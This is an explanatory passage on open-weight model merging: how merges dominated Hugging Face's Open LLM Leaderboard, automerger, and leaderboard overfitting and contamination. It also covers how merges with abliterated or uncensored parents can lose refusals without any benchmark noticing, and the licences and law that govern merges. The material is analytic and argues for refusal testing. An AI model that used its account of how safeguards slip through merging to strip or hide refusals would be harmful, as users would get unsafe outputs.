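Most are probably not tested for safety, though nobody appears to have published a count. Merges repeatedly reached the top places on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the best-known ranking of open-weight language models from 2023 to 2025, but its benchmarks never checked whether a model refuses harmful requests. Publishers could have tested this themselves, but the model cards of several well-known merges report no such test.

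### How merges reached the top and then disappeared from view

Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard, including a merge that had taken minutes to make. A high rank brought a large audience. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024) reports more than 2 million visitors to the leaderboard in ten months.

By late 2023, merges held many of the top leaderboard places. In the forum thread *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a user complained that people put great effort into fine-tuning a model, only for someone to merge it with others and rank above them. A hobbyist who tested many models said that some publishers released three versions within days to gain a fraction of a point. The tester still liked merging and recommended combining models with different blind spots. They suggested Dolphin, a family of uncensored models,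 as one of them, but didn't mention how it might affect the merged model's refusals.

Hugging Face's staff decided against ranking merges separately because some were good models. Instead, they introduced a "merge" tag and relied on publishers to use it honestly. They later hid merges from the default view, but only "as long as their metadata is correct", as they put it in *Merge tags for MoE models*. Publishers could therefore keep a merge visible by leaving the tag off.

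Some merges stayed visible on the leaderboard without a merge tag. In *Add merge tag*, ThiloteE asked for one on M7-7b, which had long been the top 7-billion-parameter model. Someone replied that the tags had been there but had somehow disappeared. In *Please add merge tag*, ThiloteE made the same request about a merge that the leaderboard listed as "pretrained", its label for new base models.

Merges were still mislabelled after Hugging Face changed the benchmarks in June 2024. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported one mislabelled merge and said there were more in the top 50. In *Incorrect hide filters on some models*, CoolSpring found that the site had recorded two merges as "not merged" but hidden them anyway, because it also wrongly recorded them as deleted. A count of top-ranked merges based on these labels would therefore be unreliable, and probably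 too low.

The Open LLM Leaderboard's staff hid merges by default because they doubted the scores. They explained this in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, in reply to gate369, who thought the default made merging look disreputable. The root problem, they wrote, was that a merge's lineage was almost impossible to see clearly. The publisher of an ordinary fine-tune knows its fine-tuning data and the pretrained model it started from. A merge may descend from merges of merges of deleted models, in which case nobody can list the data behind it.

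That data might include the leaderboard's own test questions, a problem known as contamination. The staff had noticed that after a few rounds of merging and further training, a model's high scores often didn't carry over to real use. Their explanation didn't mention refusals or uncensored ancestor models.

### What the leaderboard measured

The table lists the benchmarks in the two versions of the leaderboard.

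| First version, until June 2024 | Second version, June 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|
| ARC: school science questions | GPQA: very hard science questions written by experts |
| HellaSwag: choosing the likeliest continuation of a text | MuSR: long puzzles, such as murder mysteries |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | MMLU-Pro: a harder and cleaner version of MMLU |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | IFEval: following precise instructions, such as a required format |
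| Winogrande: working out what a pronoun refers to | BBH: 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks |
| GSM8K: school maths problems | MATH, level 5: the hardest competition maths problems |

None of the twelve benchmarks tests refusal. TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety test, but it measures whether answers are true, so a model that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon loses no points. IFEval rewards a model for doing exactly what the user asks and gives no credit for declining when it should.

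Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's first set of tests because models were reaching human-level scores on some and showed signs of having been trained on others, particularly GSM8K and TruthfulQA. It chose new tests that were high-quality, uncontaminated and relevant to skills that interested the community, but refusing harmful requests was not one of those skills.

Adding HarmBench's 400 prompts as a refusal test would have increased the number of questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard by only 1% or 2%. The leaderboard's public records for one late submission contain about 43,200 rows, though some may be duplicates. Running a judge model on the answers and dealing with its mistakes would have been harder.

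The leaderboard closed in March 2025. burtenshaw announced its retirement on Hugging Face on 14 March, a few days after its last recorded results. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as archived, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

No single ranking has replaced it. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes two current systems. One shows a model's scores on official benchmarks, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, on the model's page if its repository includes them. The other is a collection of leaderboards that community members run for particular uses. For comparing chat models, burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. A user replied that hobbyists no longer had anywhere to compare their own models with everyone else's.

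Publishers now have more control over which scores people see, and a merge's page can show a strong exam result and nothing about refusals. Voting doesn't provide that information either, since a voter who wanted an answer is unlikely to prefer a refusal.

### Automerger

Automerger took merging for benchmark scores about as far as it could go, because it removed human choice from the process. Maxime Labonne, who has published many merges and a guide to mergekit, built it as a program that ran on Hugging Face and produced merges automatically. kosti, in *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, describes how it worked:

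1. It drew two models at random from the top 20 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.
2. It picked a merging method at random, SLERP with a probability of 0.4 or DARE-TIES with a probability of 0.6.
3. It merged the models, with the same settings every time for each method.
4. It scored the result on four groups of benchmarks, covering common sense, mixed reasoning tasks, human exams and TruthfulQA.

None of these steps involved a harmful request. The program also uploaded each merge before scoring it, so a bad result couldn't stop publication. It then waited three hours and started again.

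Of the 110 automerger models in kosti's sample, 47 used one of the same five models as their base. The most common base, used 14 times, was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, which seems from its name to be a merge itself. If any of the five had lost its refusals, the loss could have spread to many descendants, including models whose publishers did not know about it.

*AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard* (Labonne, 2024) describes YamshadowExperiment28-7B, which became the top model of its size in April 2024. It was a SLERP merge of a popular fine-tune and an earlier automerger model. Labonne found that it didn't seem smarter than other successful merges and failed several maths and reasoning problems. He concluded that it might be overfitted to the leaderboard, which he thought unsurprising after randomly merging 156 models.

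Chance alone can put a merge at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose 150 merges are equally good, but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The top score will be about 1.3 points above that merge's true level, on average. A lead of that size looks like progress on a crowded leaderboard, but it would disappear on a new set of questions.

### Were the score gains real?

Some gains from merging are real, but they are probably much smaller than the leaderboard suggested. In the thread that gate369 started, one hobbyist, who admitted to having no expertise, tested models and had the impression that an ordinary fine-tune of Mistral 7B scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges scoring around 76. The proposed explanation was that many models have seen a few test questions, and merging combines these small advantages.

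*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* provides better evidence. It used four safety-trained base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. For each base, the researchers merged random subsets of 2 to 12 models from a pool of 12 public fine-tunes, with up to 15 subsets of each size. They scored every merge on 16 standard benchmarks, several of which also appeared on the leaderboard.

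Task arithmetic was the only one of the six methods that reliably beat the base model by a noticeable margin. The table shows its results, averaged over the four bases. The last two columns, calculated separately from the study, show the chance that a random subset includes at least one model labelled as abliterated. The Qwen3-8B pool contains two such models, and the other three pools contain one each.

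| Parents in the merge | Merges that beat the base | Average change in accuracy | Chance of an abliterated parent, three pools | Chance, Qwen3-8B pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 points | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 points | 17% | 32% |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 points | 33% | 58% |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 points | 50% | 77% |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 points | 100% | 100% |

A merge of two random fine-tunes was as likely to be worse than the base as better. Larger merges beat the base, but only by about a point. On three of the four bases, merging all 12 fine-tunes beat the best single fine-tune by 0.8 to 1.7 points. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, no merge size beat the best single fine-tune on average.

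Two of the more elaborate methods did worse as the number of parents grew. With 12 parents, Iso-C lost more than 5 points on average. TIES and Model Stock stayed close to the base model.

The study doesn't establish whether the scores of the leaderboard's top merges were inflated. It didn't test SLERP or DARE-TIES, the methods automerger mostly used, and it drew parents at random, while automerger chose from models that already scored well. Fine-tunes of a base model, such as the original Mistral 7B, may also improve more when merged than fine-tunes of a model already trained as an assistant. Still, a typical gain of one point makes a ten-point gain from merging alone hard to believe.

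The table also shows that the merges most certain to beat the base, which combined more models, were the most likely to contain one with its refusals removed. The effect on safety depends on each parent's weight. The study's formula adds every task vector at full strength, but its discussion describes the method as effectively averaging them. If the researchers averaged, an abliterated parent would have only a twelfth of the weight in the largest merges and would probably do little damage. At full strength, it could remove most of the refusals.

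None of the 16 benchmarks measures refusal, so the study can't show which of these happened. Its researchers do warn that combining models without understanding where their data came from can amplify undesirable behaviour.

### Why choosing by score puts no pressure on safety

If someone makes many merges and keeps the one with the highest score, refusals change only to the extent that they are related to the score. For roughly bell-shaped distributions, the relationship is

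> expected refusal rate of the winner ≈ average refusal rate + ρ × i × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between score and refusal rate among the candidate merges, and σ is the standard deviation of their refusal rates. The number i depends on how many candidates there are and is about 2.5 for the best of 100.

If ρ is 0, the winner is on average as safe as a merge picked at random, no matter how many candidates there are. If ρ is negative, choosing by score makes the winner less safe. With ρ = −0.2 and σ = 10 points, the best-scoring of 100 merges would have a refusal rate about 5 points below the average.

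Nobody has measured ρ for leaderboard merges, and it could plausibly be positive or negative. A merge that keeps more of a strong safety-trained assistant might both follow instructions better and refuse more, which would make ρ positive. But Hammoud and colleagues got less safe merges when they tuned for accuracy alone. In the automerger data, TruthfulQA scores appeared to fall as scores on the other benchmarks rose, so choosing merges by those other scores would tend to favour models that did worse on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusal, but this pattern suggests that selecting for a high average can make one desirable quality worse.

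Even if refusal rates are uncorrelated with benchmark scores (ρ = 0), about one winner in six would refuse at least 10 points less often than the typical candidate when the standard deviation of refusal rates (σ) is 10 points. It would be impossible to tell this from the winner's benchmark scores.

Repeated merging makes the problem worse because top-ranked merges become parents of later ones, as happened with YamshadowExperiment28-7B. People might eventually notice a contaminated or badly broken model by comparing its scores with its behaviour in ordinary use. But a merge that has lost some of its refusals works normally for nearly everyone, so users have little reason to report it.

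### What the cards of well-known merges report

The model cards of three well-known merges show what a careful reader can learn before downloading one. The share of all top merges with similar gaps is unknown.

The model card for YamshadowExperiment28-7B, automerger's top-ranked model, is unusually open about how Labonne's program made it. It names both parents and includes the full merging configuration, so anyone with the parents' weights could rebuild the model. Labonne repeats the warning about overfitting and mentions that the model sometimes breaks down and repeats the same fragment of text. The card reports results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a test of emotional intelligence and a group of general benchmarks, but no refusal test.

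The model card for **MythoMax-L2-13B**, a merge that was popular for role-play and fiction, includes no safety test and no benchmark scores. Together AI offers the model as a hosted service through its *MythoMax-L2 API*. Gryphe, the model's maker, lists its parents on the card as MythoLogic-L2 and Huginn. Gryphe mixed them in a different ratio for each of 363 blocks of weights, so no single coefficient could indicate how much of either parent's behaviour the merge kept.

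The model card *Huginn-13b-FP16*, by The-Face-Of-Goonery, describes Huginn-13b as "a merge of a lot of different models" and gives loose names such as hermes, beluga and chronos, without versions or proportions. The card reports results on the first leaderboard's six benchmarks, where the model averaged 54.89, but nothing about refusals.

MythoMax's other parent, MythoLogic-L2, has a clearer history. Gryphe built it from three named fine-tunes, Hermes, Chronos and Airoboros, in nearly equal parts. Nous Research advertises the "absence of OpenAI censorship mechanisms" on the model card for the first, *Nous Hermes Llama2 13b*. Models called hermes, chronos and airoboros also went into Huginn, so MythoMax probably inherited from all three through both parents.

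MythoMax's own card includes none of this, but the cards it links to give reason to suspect that the model refuses few requests. One grandparent's makers presented its lack of censorship as a strength, and none of the ancestors named on these cards is Llama 2's safety-trained chat version, so the merge would have had few refusals to inherit. The cards don't report any measurement that would confirm this, and Huginn's parents are listed too vaguely to reconstruct the full ancestry.

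*Mythalion 13B* merges MythoMax with Pygmalion-2. The evidence on its model card is the opinion of testers who preferred it to MythoMax for role-play and chat. A model that seldom refuses may be a better tool for a fiction writer, so its makers had no obvious reason to measure refusals. The lack of a test matters more when someone uses the model, or a later merge built from it, as a general assistant.

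### Who has to test a merge?

Publishers generally don't have to test an ordinary merge for refusals before releasing it. Hugging Face's content policy restricts hosted content such as malicious code and sexual content involving minors, but it doesn't require publishers to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. 10a Labs found thousands of models on the site openly labelled as uncensored, which suggests that a low refusal rate alone doesn't get a model removed.

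The parent models' licences may add conditions, but they generally don't require safety testing. Meta's licence for Llama 2 covers derivative works, so anyone who publishes a merge of Llama 2 models has to pass the licence on. It also binds users to a policy that forbids uses such as weapons development and requires them to tell end users about known dangers of their AI system. A publisher who never ran a safety test may not know of any. Mistral 7B's Apache 2.0 licence has no comparable list of forbidden uses.

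Merges can also lose their parents' licence terms. The Llama 2 licence applies to Mythalion, according to its card, while MythoMax's card lists its licence only as "other". Automerger labelled a merge Apache if one parent had an Apache licence and neither had the common non-commercial one. A merge of an Apache model and a model under Meta's licence would therefore have appeared without Meta's restrictions.

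European law sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and someone who modifies a model can become responsible for the modified version. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, the modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Merging falls far below that line. By a common estimate, training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to

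> 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Merging two such models takes around ten operations per weight, or about 10¹¹, which is a trillion times too little. Merging also isn't training in the usual sense. Counting the parents' fine-tuning would rarely change the answer, since a run over 100 million tokens takes only about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

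The compute rule works reasonably well for fine-tuning, where a bigger training run usually means a bigger change to the model, but badly for merging, which can remove a large share of a model's refusals with almost no compute. Even a publisher who exceeded the compute threshold would mostly have to document the model and its training data. The Act requires adversarial testing only for models that pose what it calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

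A company that builds a product on a merge may face requirements that a hobbyist's upload does not, for example if the product is a medical or hiring tool. The first person with a clear reason to test a merge is therefore often the one who puts it in front of users, and that person may know little about its parents. The publisher is better placed to test it, because the files needed for a comparison are usually still on the computer that made the merge. A static test of the merge and its safest parent takes only a few hundred prompts, and the result would fit on one line of the model card.
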